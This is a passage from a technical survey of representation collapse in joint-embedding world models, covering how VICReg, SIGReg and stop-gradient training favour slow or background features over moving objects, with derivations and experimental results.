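In video, a positive pair can consist of two successive frames. Take one embedding coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between its value now and its value one frame later. The best linear prediction of the next value is $\rho z_t$, and its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(z_{t+1} - \rho z_t)^2 = 1 - 2\rho^2 + \rho^2 = 1 - \rho^2.$$

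A method without a predictor compares the two values directly. In that case VICReg's alignment loss is $2(1 - \rho)$, and the diagonal part of the Barlow Twins loss is $(1 - \rho)^2$.

| Feature that the coordinate encodes | $\rho$ | With a linear predictor | VICReg, direct match | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed background | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving object | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
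| Coin-flip signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Light that switches at every frame | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All four features have a variance of 1, so the variance penalty is zero for each. If the embedding has a single coordinate, the background gives the lowest value of every loss among the first three features. Direct matching favours slow features, while a prediction loss favours predictable ones, even if they change quickly, like the light that switches at every frame.

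With more coordinates, the encoder can represent the object once it has run out of easier features. It may never run out, because it can keep making new uncorrelated coordinates from the background, as in the cosine example.

Predicting further ahead increases the prediction error for moving objects. If the object's next value depends only on its current one, the correlation falls from 0.8 after one frame to $0.8^4$ after four, and the error rises from 0.36 to about 0.83. Extra information can reduce the error. For example, a predictor that receives a robot's action may predict the robot's arm exactly, with an error of 0.

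This preference predates JEPAs. Slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced in 2002, finds outputs that change as little as possible over time while having zero mean, unit variance and no correlation with each other. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* shows that for such outputs, minimizing change is the same as maximizing the correlation between successive values. *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective* (2025) describes a 2009 variant that replaced the strict constraints with penalties, as VICReg does.

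### Zero loss from copying the background

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, prove that a world model can reach zero VICReg loss without recording anything that moves. They compute the variance and covariance penalties at each time step, across the sequences in a batch. Suppose that every sequence has a background of random noise, which stays the same from frame to frame but differs between sequences. Let the encoder copy some of these noise values into its output $s_t$, and let the predictor return its input unchanged whatever the action. Then each part of the loss is zero:

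- **Prediction.** The background doesn't change, so $s_{t+1} = s_t$ and the prediction is exact.
- **Variance.** Each noise value differs between sequences. Once its standard deviation is at least 1, which the encoder can ensure by scaling it up, the penalty is zero.
- **Covariance.** The noise values are independent, so their covariances are zero. In a finite batch, chance leaves small covariances, but these would also appear with a good encoder.

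No encoder can achieve a loss below zero. The same solution minimizes SimCLR's contrastive loss when the negatives come from other sequences, but negatives from the same sequence would penalize it.

### The moving-dot experiment

To see whether training finds this solution, Sobal and colleagues made short videos of a dot moving in a square. Each video has 17 frames and 16 actions, each specifying the dot's next displacement. They added a background of either random pixels or a small photograph. The background either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within a video but differed between videos.

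The researchers trained JEPAs with the VICReg and SimCLR losses, a model that reconstructs the image, and an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action from the representations of two successive frames. They trained every method on one million sequences. For each type and brightness of noise, they tried 100 random settings, then ran the best one with three seeds.

For the test, the model encoded only the first frame and used the actions to predict the remaining representations. A linear probe then estimated the dot's position at all 17 steps. A poor score can therefore come from the encoder, the predictor, or a position that the representation encodes nonlinearly.

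All methods worked without a background and with one that changed at every frame. Both JEPAs failed when the background was fixed, whether it was random pixels or a photograph. Reconstruction still worked when the brightest background pixel was 1.5 times as bright as the dot, and inverse dynamics worked in every condition. The dot was therefore visible, and the same encoder architecture could preserve it when trained with other objectives. The regularizer was the same for fixed and changing backgrounds, so the failure depended on whether the background stayed fixed.

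The size of the model helps explain this result. The images had 28 × 28 pixels, so a random background supplied 784 independent values. The representation had only 512 coordinates, so the background could fill all of them without penalty.

JEPAs did have one advantage. With settings chosen for videos without noise, they coped with changing backgrounds, while reconstruction failed on changing random pixels.

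### The three-dot test

A second dataset had three dots and no noise. The actions controlled one dot, hidden actions controlled another in the same way, and the third stayed still within each video but changed position between videos. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated positions, in units of the square's side length.

| Method | Controlled dot | Randomly moving dot | Stationary dot |
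|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised training | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

VICReg preserved information about the stationary dot but did worse than an untrained network on the controlled one. Although the stationary dot has only two coordinates, nonlinear functions of them can fill 512 dimensions, and the covariance penalty permits this.

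Sobal and colleagues conclude that both JEPAs captured only the stationary dot. But the SimCLR encoder probably also recorded where the two moving dots started, while its predictor failed to use the actions. SimCLR's error on the randomly moving dot was 0.193, close to the 0.180 of supervised training, and nobody can predict that dot's path from the first frame. SimCLR's error was the same for the controlled dot. VICReg's higher errors are better evidence that its encoder dropped the moving dots.

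Sobal and colleagues conjecture that a JEPA trained on dash-cam videos might learn cloud patterns, which are easy to predict, instead of the behaviour of other road users. They did not test this, and they caution that their results on a toy dataset may not carry over to larger models and more complicated videos. Karmann and colleagues later tested fixed backgrounds in versions of the games Pong, Dino and Golf.

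### Whether training prefers the background

Training won't necessarily find a bad encoder that has zero loss, because a good encoder might reach zero too. In the moving-dot videos, the dot's position and the action together determine its next position exactly, so an encoder that records the dot's position, with a predictor that has learned how actions move it, would also have no prediction error. The proof doesn't establish which of the two solutions training will find.

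Some evidence comes from a navigation task in which an agent must pass through a door in a wall. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) moved the wall between episodes, which made it a slow feature. Their full world model combined variance and covariance penalties with inverse dynamics and a penalty on rapid change, and its plans succeeded 97% of the time. Without inverse dynamics, success fell to 1%. Terver and colleagues attribute the drop to the problem that Sobal and colleagues identified, but the penalty on rapid change was still active and also favours slow features. It is also unclear from planning success alone which feature the encoder lost.

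Background information can also survive further training with VICReg. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) started from pretrained image encoders whose strongest directions of variation reflected the background. It trained a new embedding with the standard VICReg penalties for 50 epochs, and the strongest direction still separated the backgrounds.

In an appendix to *H-JEPA*, their October 2026 paper on hierarchical world models, Zhang, Terver and colleagues answer the objection more directly. They divide what a camera shows into background, foreground and distractors. The background stays constant within an episode and differs between episodes. The foreground responds to the agent's actions, though contact or occlusion can make it partly unpredictable. Distractors move unpredictably and don't respond to the agent's actions. An encoder has undergone slow-feature collapse if its output depends only on the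 background.

Their first result extends the zero-loss proof to any regularizer that depends only on the overall distribution of single embeddings, not their order in time. This includes variance and covariance penalties as well as SIGReg. The proof assumes that one frame is enough to identify the background, and that backgrounds vary continuously, so no single background has a positive probability. An encoder can then convert the background into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and convert that number into embeddings with whatever distribution minimizes the regularizer. If the predictor returns its input, the prediction loss and the regularizer are both zero. Unlike the 2022 proof, this one does not require the noise to be Gaussian. However, it allows the encoder to be any mathematical function, including one that a real network might be unable to learn.

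The second result concerns cost. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the lowest prediction error that any predictor can achieve for a given encoder. Let $\nu$ be the variance that remains in the next embedding $z_{t+1}$ when the complete state of the scene, $\xi_t$, and the action, $a_t$, are known. Then

$$\mathcal{E} \;\ge\; \nu = \mathbb{E}\,\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Var}(z_{t+1} \mid \xi_t, a_t) \;\ge\; 0.$$

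The inequality holds because a predictor that sees only the embedding and the action can't do better than one that knows the complete state. $\mathcal{E}$ is zero only if the current embedding and the action fully determine the next embedding. An encoder that records only the background meets this condition, so its loss is lower than that of an encoder that records a gripper that sometimes slips, because part of the gripper's motion is unpredictable.

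Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem allows a tie when the foreground is fully predictable, but they still present the three-dot errors as following the order it predicts. The theorem explains why VICReg lost the randomly moving dot but not why it lost the controlled one, whose motion is exactly predictable from its actions. Something in the training process must have favoured the stationary dot, probably because recording it reduces the loss immediately, whereas recording the controlled dot helps only after the predictor has learned what the actions do.

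Zhang and colleagues also trained world models on DROID, a set of videos of people remotely operating robot arms, in which the scene changes with every episode. They tried five weights for SIGReg, with three seeds each and no inverse dynamics. In all fifteen runs, the predictor almost stopped responding to the actions. Raising the weight sixteenfold delayed the decline in planning from about epoch 7 to epoch 48 but didn't prevent it. In the runs that continued past epoch 50, changes within an episode made up less than 2% of the representation's variance.

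These runs are the best evidence that an encoder can learn to represent the background even when the regularizer keeps the embeddings spread out. They used SIGReg, though, so the evidence about VICReg comes from the smaller experiments with dots and rooms. The results also depend on the scenes, because a background that is identical in every episode can't supply the variance the regularizer requires, and the encoder has to record something else. The same method worked without inverse dynamics in simulated tasks with a fixed camera and background. This kind of collapse should therefore be a greater risk for a dash-cam than for a camera fixed above one machine.

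### Penalties that act across time

A loss can rule out the background solution if it compares embeddings from the same sequence. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the variance penalty along time as well as across the batch. A coordinate that copies the background has no variance within a sequence, so it incurs almost the full penalty along time. They combine this temporal penalty with inverse dynamics, so their planning results don't isolate its effect.

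Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler change that rewards differences between successive embeddings. Let $w$ be the weight of the reward. For the coordinate in the earlier example, the combined cost is

$$1 - \rho^2 - 2w(1 - \rho) = (1 - \rho)(1 + \rho - 2w).$$

The background's loss is still 0, so a changing feature has a lower loss only if $w$ exceeds $(1 + \rho)/2$. This threshold is 0.5 for the coin-flip signal and 0.9 for the moving object. A weight of 0.7 would therefore give the random signal a lower loss than the background, but the object a higher one. In the experiments, the reward kept the predictor responsive to actions, but planning remained poor. On a scale where 0 means that the arm doesn't move and 100 means that it follows the expert's path, the best of three weights averaged 2.4 at the end of training.

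Adding an inverse-dynamics term brought that score to 30.7. If the embeddings contain only the background, the action can't be predicted from two successive embeddings. The lowest possible inverse-dynamics error is then 1, provided the actions are scaled to unit variance and unrelated to the scene. Zhang and colleagues gave this term a weight of 50, so the penalty for a collapsed encoder is 50.

That penalty protects only features that help identify the agent's actions. In the three-dot test, inverse dynamics preserved the controlled dot but had an error of 0.272 on the stationary one, slightly worse than an untrained network. The penalty also does not protect information about a pedestrian whose movements reveal nothing about the car's steering or braking.

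## Forcing embeddings into a fixed distribution

As the cosine example showed, an encoder can satisfy a covariance penalty with many functions of a single number. Distribution matching tries to prevent this by prescribing the whole distribution of the embeddings. For example, the cosine coordinate $\sqrt{2}\cos(\pi x)$ never goes beyond ±1.41, but about 16% of standard Gaussian values do, so a test for a Gaussian shape can detect the difference.

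### How SIGReg works

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, designed SIGReg as a statistical test of whether a batch of embeddings could be a sample from a standard Gaussian. For a batch of $n$ embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$, it has four steps:

1. Draw $M$ random directions, each a vector $a$ of length 1.
2. Project every embedding onto each direction. This gives $M$ lists of $n$ numbers, $u_i = a^\top z_i$.
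3. Compare each list with a one-dimensional standard Gaussian.
4. Average the $M$ results.

The comparison in the third step is the Epps–Pulley test. It uses the characteristic function, the average of $e^{itu}$, which identifies a distribution completely when known for every $t$. For a standard Gaussian it is $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the test measures

$$T(a) = n\int \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} e^{itu_i} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 w(t)\,dt,$$

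where $w(t)$ gives less weight to large $t$. The published code approximates the integral with 17 values of $t$ between −5 and 5.

Balestriero and LeCun chose the Epps–Pulley test over two other kinds of test. Matching a finite number of moments, such as the variance and skewness, doesn't determine a distribution, and adding higher moments makes training unstable. Tests based on cumulative distributions require sorting, which is slow across many processors. The Epps–Pulley test needs only averages, and its gradient stays bounded for any input.

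By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions are identical if their projections match in every direction. Training can check only some directions, but it draws new ones at every step. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, 16 directions redrawn at each step worked better than thousands that stayed fixed.

### The argument for a Gaussian

LeJEPA adds SIGReg to an alignment term and balances the two with one weight. Balestriero and LeCun chose a target distribution with the same variance in every direction, an isotropic Gaussian, because an encoder's designer doesn't know which tasks it will be used for.

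Suppose an embedding stores a feature along a direction with variance $s$, and a linear probe is trained with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The probe recovers the feature at $s/(s+\lambda)$ of its true size. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is 91% for $s = 1$ but 9% for $s = 0.01$. If the variances are unequal, the probe will therefore do worse on tasks that depend on low-variance directions. For nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian uniquely minimizes the main term in a measure of the prediction's bias.

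The proof for linear probes compares two embeddings that hold the same features and differ only in how much variance each direction has. It therefore supports using a Gaussian to store features, but does not establish which features the encoder stores.

### LeWorldModel

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, applied SIGReg to video with actions. Their encoder turns each frame into 192 numbers, $z_t$, and a predictor uses the recent embeddings and the action $a_t$ to predict $z_{t+1}$. The loss is

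$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + 0.1\,\text{SIGReg}(Z).$$

LeWorldModel uses no stop-gradient or EMA target. Gradients pass through both the prediction and its target, so only SIGReg prevents collapse. LeWorldModel has one loss setting to tune, compared with six for an earlier world model based on VICReg. It plans by searching for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to that of a goal image. Its success rate at pushing a block into position was 18% higher than the earlier model's.

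This result depends on SIGReg. When *No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026) removed it without a replacement, the prediction loss fell almost to zero and success in a two-room navigation task dropped from 85.5% to 28.0%.

The Gaussian shape can also help a planner directly. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) describes a planning aid whose derivation assumes Gaussian embeddings. In the same navigation task, replacing SIGReg with a sparse, non-Gaussian target preserved 87% of the aid's benefit, while replacing SIGReg with a stop-gradient eliminated it.

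### When LeJEPA recovers the world's variables

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* contains the strongest theoretical result in SIGReg's favour. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero describe the world by $n$ hidden variables, such as positions and colours, which an unknown process turns into images. They prove that LeJEPA recovers all of these variables, up to a rotation or reflection, under the following assumptions:

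- The variables are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian.
- Between the two members of a positive pair, every variable changes by the same rule, $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1.
- The embedding has exactly $n$ coordinates.
- The embeddings match the Gaussian target exactly, and training reaches the lowest possible alignment loss.

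The proof splits each embedding coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The part of degree $k$ has a correlation of $\rho^k$ between the members of a pair. If $\rho = 0.9$, the first three correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore raises the alignment loss. The loss reaches its minimum, $2(1-\rho)n$, only when every coordinate is linear, and a linear probe can then recover every variable.

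The Gaussian is the only distribution in this class of worlds for which the best-correlated function of a variable is a straight line. For other distributions that function always increases, but it curves, so an encoder with the lowest loss would distort the variable. This Gaussian condition applies to the variables in the world. For the embedding, the proof requires only uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance. In simulations with up to 1,024 variables, VICReg did as well as SIGReg, and both recovered the variables with an $R^2$ above 0.999.

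These assumptions remove the competition between features that causes problems elsewhere, because all variables are equally predictable and the embedding has room for each one. A completely fixed background would need $\rho = 1$, which the theorem excludes. The theorem also doesn't cover a two-colour warning light or an indicator for a rare object, because neither is Gaussian.

Even in this ideal setting, the incentive to keep a variable can be small. If an encoder replaces one variable with a quadratic function of another, the alignment loss rises by $2\rho(1-\rho)$, which is only about 0.02 when $\rho = 0.99$. The paper's bound for imperfect training divides by the same factor, so an excess alignment loss of $\delta$ permits a recovery error of roughly $\delta / (2\rho(1-\rho))$, or about $50\delta$ in this case.

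The problem gets worse when variables change at different rates. Suppose a slowly changing background variable has $\rho = 0.99$ and an object's position has $\rho = 0.8$. The background's polynomial parts up to degree 22 all have correlations above 0.8, since $0.99^{22} \approx 0.802$. A covariance penalty would let an encoder use all 22 before it recorded the object. An exact Gaussian target would not, because the quadratic part, $(z^2-1)/\sqrt{2}$, never falls below −0.71, while a Gaussian has no lower bound. SIGReg therefore has an advantage over VICReg here in principle, although a completely fixed background can still satisfy it. The size of the advantage depends on how strictly SIGReg enforces the target.

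### How strictly SIGReg enforces its target

In practice, SIGReg is not very strict. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) created batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates, confined them to fewer dimensions, and then adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions passed the test, with lower SIGReg values than real Gaussian samples. Of those confined to 32 dimensions, 90% passed. With 256 coordinates, a batch could pass with three quarters of its dimensions missing.

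The reason is that a random direction mixes all dimensions. If a $d$-dimensional embedding uses only $r$ dimensions but has the right total variance, the variance of its projections still differs between directions, with a variance of $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$. For $d = 64$ and $r = 48$, this is 0.010. Chance alone produces about $2/n$, or 0.008 in a batch of 256, so the missing dimensions are hard to detect. Sampling more directions doesn't help, because neither number depends on $M$, but increasing the batch to 1,024 does help, because it lowers the chance variation to 0.002. An encoder trained with SIGReg can therefore leave many directions unused with little increase in its loss, which fits the low effective rank that Demirel and colleagues measured.

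The alignment term also pulls embeddings away from the target distribution. When all the distorted versions of image $i$ have embeddings of length $r_i$, the alignment loss is proportional to $\sum_i r_i^2 D_i$, where $D_i$ measures how much their directions disagree. Ambiguous images have a large $D_i$, so training shortens their embeddings. This can make length depend on direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian.

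Das and Chaudhari propose PolarReg, which matches the lengths of embeddings and the angles between them to those of a Gaussian but doesn't require the lengths and angles to be independent of each other. Average accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was 78.9% with SIGReg, 81.0% with PolarReg's basic form, and 80.0% when PolarReg also required independence. Letting the embeddings depart from a Gaussian thus improved classification. It may also help a monitor, since the length of a PolarReg embedding helped to detect images unlike the training data.

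### The preference for evenly sized groups

A regularizer that spreads embeddings out can also favour features that divide the data evenly. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) relates several such methods to K-means, which sorts data into groups around central points and works best when the groups are about the same size. SwAV, a clustering method, explicitly enforces groups of equal size. MSN, which softly assigns images to learned prototypes, rewards equal use of the prototypes. The paper proves the connection to K-means for VICReg, using a simplified loss with a large weight on alignment, and extends it to SimCLR under further conditions.

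An experiment tested the effect by training encoders on ImageNet with either balanced or imbalanced batches. Balanced batches contained images from 960 classes, while imbalanced batches contained images from only two classes for VICReg and MSN, or eight for SimCLR. In both cases, each image had the same chance of appearing during training. The table gives the change in percentage points on three later tasks when imbalanced batches replaced balanced ones.

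| Method | ImageNet classes | Plant and animal species | Distance in rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The first three methods compute their anti-collapse terms from the batch, whereas MAE reconstructs pixels and data2vec predicts representations without using batch statistics. If a batch contains only two classes, differences between classes can't provide all the variation the regularizer requires, so the encoder also has to use differences within each class. Pictures generated from MSN's prototypes support this explanation. They showed recognizable classes after balanced training, but mainly shape, pose or texture after imbalanced training.

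Assran and colleagues isolated the regularizer more directly in another experiment. They pasted a handwritten digit into the top left corner of small grey photographs, with digit frequencies proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k = 1$ to 10, so the most common digit appeared in about 20% of images and the rarest in about 6%. They trained one encoder with a penalty that favoured groups of equal size and another with a penalty that favoured groups following the digits' own distribution. An image's nearest neighbours had different digits under the first penalty but the same digit under the second.

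The digit was visible to both encoders, and one encoded it, so the preferred group sizes caused the difference. This is the clearest evidence so far that an anti-collapse regularizer can itself suppress a feature, although a probe might still have found the digit in a low-variance direction.

The same change helped on a natural dataset of about 8,100 species, some much more common than others. Replacing the equal-size preference with the true class frequencies raised species accuracy from 29.1% to 32.1%, while a generic preference for unequal groups raised it to 30.1%. The generic preference hurt when training on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly equal in size, cutting accuracy on the same species task from 41.9% to 22.0%. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how much the rare species gained.

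If images are divided into 1,000 strictly equal groups, each group holds 0.1% of them. A rare hazard that appears in 0.01% of the images must then share its group with nine times as many other images, so the group assignment doesn't identify it.

The implication for SIGReg is less clear. A coordinate that marks whether an object is present, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, takes the values ±1 if the object appears in half the images. If the object appears in 1%, the values are 9.95 and −0.10, which is much farther from a bell curve. But in a 192-dimensional embedding whose other coordinates are Gaussian, the rare object's coordinate shifts the characteristic function of a typical projection by only about 0.0004 at $t = 1$, while random variation in a batch of 256 is about 0.05. SIGReg would therefore hardly penalize the encoder for either keeping or dropping this coordinate. Whether the encoder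 kept it would depend on the alignment term and the remaining capacity.

### World models that avoid collapse but lose objects

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. A white ball bounces by itself, and a red ball moves only in response to actions. The task is to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. Across pairs of frames, the rank correlation between the distance separating the embeddings and the distance a ball had moved was 0.40 for the white ball and almost exactly zero for the red one. Plans succeeded 1.1% of the time.

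They then trained a small extra network to recover the balls' positions from the embedding. The correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43 and planning success to 92.4%, so the same kind of encoder could record the red ball's position. The white ball moved constantly, so a preference for slow features can't explain why the encoder recorded it better. As with the controlled dot in the three-dot test, the encoder probably recorded the red ball less well because the predictor first has to learn what the actions do.

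The distance measure doesn't prove that the encoder dropped the red ball. In a robot-arm task, LeWorldModel succeeded 84.8% of the time even though the same correlation was only 0.01. The planning failures are real even if the encoder kept the ball, because this planner chooses actions by distance. Zhu and colleagues also used a standard SIGReg weight, whereas Karmann and colleagues had recovered a lost ball by changing the training settings.

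Fixed backgrounds cause a more complete loss of information. In *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models*, Bui, Pippos and Dayoub (2026) trained LeWorldModel on videos of a robot arm, a cube, a drawer and a window. A linear probe could read the positions of the arm and cube. After they overlaid noise that stayed fixed within each episode, the probe could read neither position, and a decoder trained to redraw the scene also failed. A version that received three-dimensional point clouds kept both positions under comparable noise, so the sensor also affected the outcome. These results come from one training seed.

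In the same study, slow features were useful when there was no noise. Bui and colleagues kept only the slowest 42 of the trained embedding's 192 directions. In the point-cloud version, a linear probe's estimate of the cube's position still had a correlation of 0.95 with the true position, while the correlation for the arm fell to 0.47. Measuring distance to the goal in these directions raised average planning success from 15.8% to 21.6%. This works because little in the scene moves unless the robot moves it. Bui and colleagues warn that with other moving agents or changing light, the slow directions could omit what matters and keep distractions.

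Boylan and Hokamp compared SIGReg with another safeguard against collapse, using the same encoder, data and planner. They replaced SIGReg with a form of inverse dynamics, in which the model has to pick, from all the actions in the batch, the one that produced each change between two embeddings. The table gives average planning success over three seeds.

| Task | SIGReg | Identifying actions |
|---|---|---|
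| Navigation between two rooms | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| Moving a two-joint arm | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Pushing a block | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| Moving a cube | 66.2% | 78.8% |
| Scene with several objects | 58.0% | 80.0% |

In the last task, random actions succeeded in 52% of 50 trials, so SIGReg was barely better than chance although its embeddings hadn't collapsed. Boylan and Hokamp suggest that the Gaussian shape becomes a constraint when an embedding has to represent several objects. Their comparison can't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the replacement gives the encoder information about actions that SIGReg doesn't. Training with both terms would help distinguish the two explanations. The block-pushing result shows that, with the replacement, an encoder can identify the action from the pusher and still record the block poorly.

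### Changing how the target is enforced

SIGReg's gradient fades when every embedding is close to zero, which is when the push away from collapse is most needed. The gradient for a projected value $u$ contains the factor $\sin(tu)$, and if every embedding is close to zero, so are $u$ and this factor. *VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) addresses this by controlling scale with VICReg's variance penalty and using random projections only to compare the shape of the distribution with a Gaussian, which lets a designer weight the two parts separately.

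Neither part refers to a particular feature. In Zhu and colleagues' two-ball task, VISReg also avoided collapse but lost information about the red ball. Both balls are always in view in that task, and Das and Chaudhari's comparison with VISReg uses overall ImageNet accuracy, so neither test measures how VISReg treats rare features.

Dataset-level regularization keeps the same target distribution but fits the whole dataset to it instead of each batch. In *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) encode the whole training set twice per epoch. They project the embeddings onto 256 random directions, rank the images along each direction, and assign every image the Gaussian value that corresponds to its rank. These values serve as the image's targets until the next update, and training pulls its projections towards them. A rare image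 therefore has targets based on the full dataset, even if its batch contains nothing similar.

They tested rare classes by removing many of the images of some classes from medical datasets and measuring how often a classifier recognized images from those classes. Recall on the reduced classes was 6.2 percentage points higher with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and 8.6 points higher with a linear probe, than when the same Gaussian matching was done within batches. The batch version also matched ranks instead of using the Epps–Pulley test, so this isn't a direct comparison with LeJEPA's SIGReg.

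Part of the gain probably comes from a better encoder overall, since accuracy on two-dimensional biomedical images also rose by about 5 points in the main experiments. Almpanakis and Kreshuk note that using the full dataset doesn't give rare classes more weight. An object in one image out of 10,000 accounts for only 0.01% of the targets, and the targets don't single it out because they follow the encoder's existing ranking. Their rare classes were also categories of whole images, which are easier to detect than a small hazard in an ordinary scene.

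## Stop-gradients and moving-average targets

SimSiam and BYOL learn from pairs of distorted images. They avoid collapse through the way they update their weights, whereas VICReg and SIGReg add a penalty to the loss. The update rule also influences which features the encoder learns.

### How the target is updated

SimSiam passes both versions of an image, $x$ and $x'$, through the same network $f$. A predictor $g$ then tries to turn the first embedding into the second:

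$$\mathcal{L} = \|g(f(x)) - \operatorname{sg}(f(x'))\|^2.$$

The stop-gradient, $\operatorname{sg}$, makes each update treat the target as fixed and move the prediction towards it. The target still changes from step to step because it comes from the same network.

BYOL, which Grill and colleagues introduced in 2020, takes the target from a second network instead. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the first network and $\bar\theta$ for those of the second, then after each training step

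$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta.$$

I-JEPA and its video counterpart, V-JEPA, use the same rule. In I-JEPA, the EMA target encodes the whole image to produce the representations of the hidden blocks. *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Mo and Tong, 2024) raises $m$ from 0.996 to 1 during training. At 0.996, the target moves 0.4% of the way to the encoder at each step, so it would take about 173 steps to get halfway there if the encoder stopped changing.

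SimSiam learns useful features without a slowly drifting target, so the common explanation that such a target forces the encoder to learn real features in order to match it is incomplete. *BiJEPA* (2026) repeats this explanation.

### Why a direction grows or dies

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) gives a better explanation by analyzing a linear encoder and a linear predictor. Under its assumptions, the embedding splits into separate directions, called eigen-directions, each of which follows its own equations.

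Take a feature with variance $v$ in either version of an image and covariance $c$ between the two versions. Let $w$ be the weight that the encoder gives the feature, $p$ the predictor's weight for it, and $\eta$ the strength of weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. For SimSiam with equal learning rates,

$$\dot w = w\,p\,(c - v p) - \eta w, \qquad \dot p = w^2 (c - v p) - \eta p,$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. Tian and colleagues give every direction the same $c$ and $v$, but the equations keep this form when the values differ, provided that the features are uncorrelated.

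Suppose first that there is no weight decay. As long as $p$ is positive but below $c/v$, the prediction is too small for the target. A larger encoder weight $w$ brings it closer, so $w$ grows. By the next step the target has grown too, and this repeats until $p$ reaches $c/v$. The growth happens because each update ignores its own effect on the target, not because the loss rewards larger weights.

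Both the stop-gradient and the predictor are necessary. If gradients also pass through the target, the encoder's equation becomes

$$\dot w = -w\,\big[v(1 + p^2) - 2pc\big].$$

Since $c$ can't exceed $v$, the bracket is never negative, and $w$ shrinks towards zero. Without a predictor, $p$ is fixed at 1 and the rate is $w(c - v)$, which is negative whenever the two versions differ in the feature.

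Weight decay changes what happens to weak directions. The encoder weight now grows only if $p(c - vp)$ exceeds $\eta$, and this expression can never be larger than $c^2/4v$. Consider two features:

- **Feature A** has a covariance of 1.0 and a variance of 2.0.
- **Feature B** has a covariance of 0.50 and a variance of 0.55.

With $\eta = 0.05$, the encoder weight for A grows only while $p$ is between 0.06 and 0.44, and the weight for B only while $p$ is between 0.11 and 0.79. If a feature's encoder and predictor weights start equal and below the lower limit, both decay to zero, even though the data contain the feature and the training pairs preserve part of it. If $\eta$ is above 0.125 for A or 0.114 for B, that feature's weights decay to zero wherever they start.

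Weight decay also helps balance the encoder and predictor, because it shrinks the difference $w^2 - p^2$ at a rate of $2\eta$. A higher learning rate for the predictor can rescue a direction whose $p$ began too small, but it leaves the encoder with a smaller final weight. An EMA target lags behind a growing encoder, which weakens the pull towards growth. If the target's weight is half the encoder's, the highest tolerable weight decay falls to a quarter of its previous value until the target catches up.

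These equations use squared distance, whereas most working versions of BYOL and SimSiam use cosine similarity. *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL* (Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke, 2023) extended the analysis to cosine similarity. It describes the predictor as an implicit variance regularizer, because the dynamics keep the embeddings spread out even though the loss has no term that encourages this.

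### Which features a deep encoder favours

The ratio $\rho = c/v$ is the regression coefficient, which is the slope of the best linear prediction of a feature's value in one version from its value in the other. It is 0.50 for feature A and 0.91 for feature B. When the feature has the same variance in both versions, as in the earlier examples with video frames, $\rho$ is also the correlation between its two values.

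Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, worked out how $c$ and $\rho$ affect learning when the encoder has $L$ linear layers. They compared self-distillation, in which the network predicts its own stop-gradient output, with reconstruction of the input itself. If $w$ is the combined weight of all the layers for one feature, then

$$\text{self-distillation:}\quad \dot w = c\,\big(w^{3-1/L} - w^3/\rho\big),$$
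$$\text{reconstruction:}\quad \dot w = c\,\big(w^{2-1/L} - w^3/\rho\big).$$

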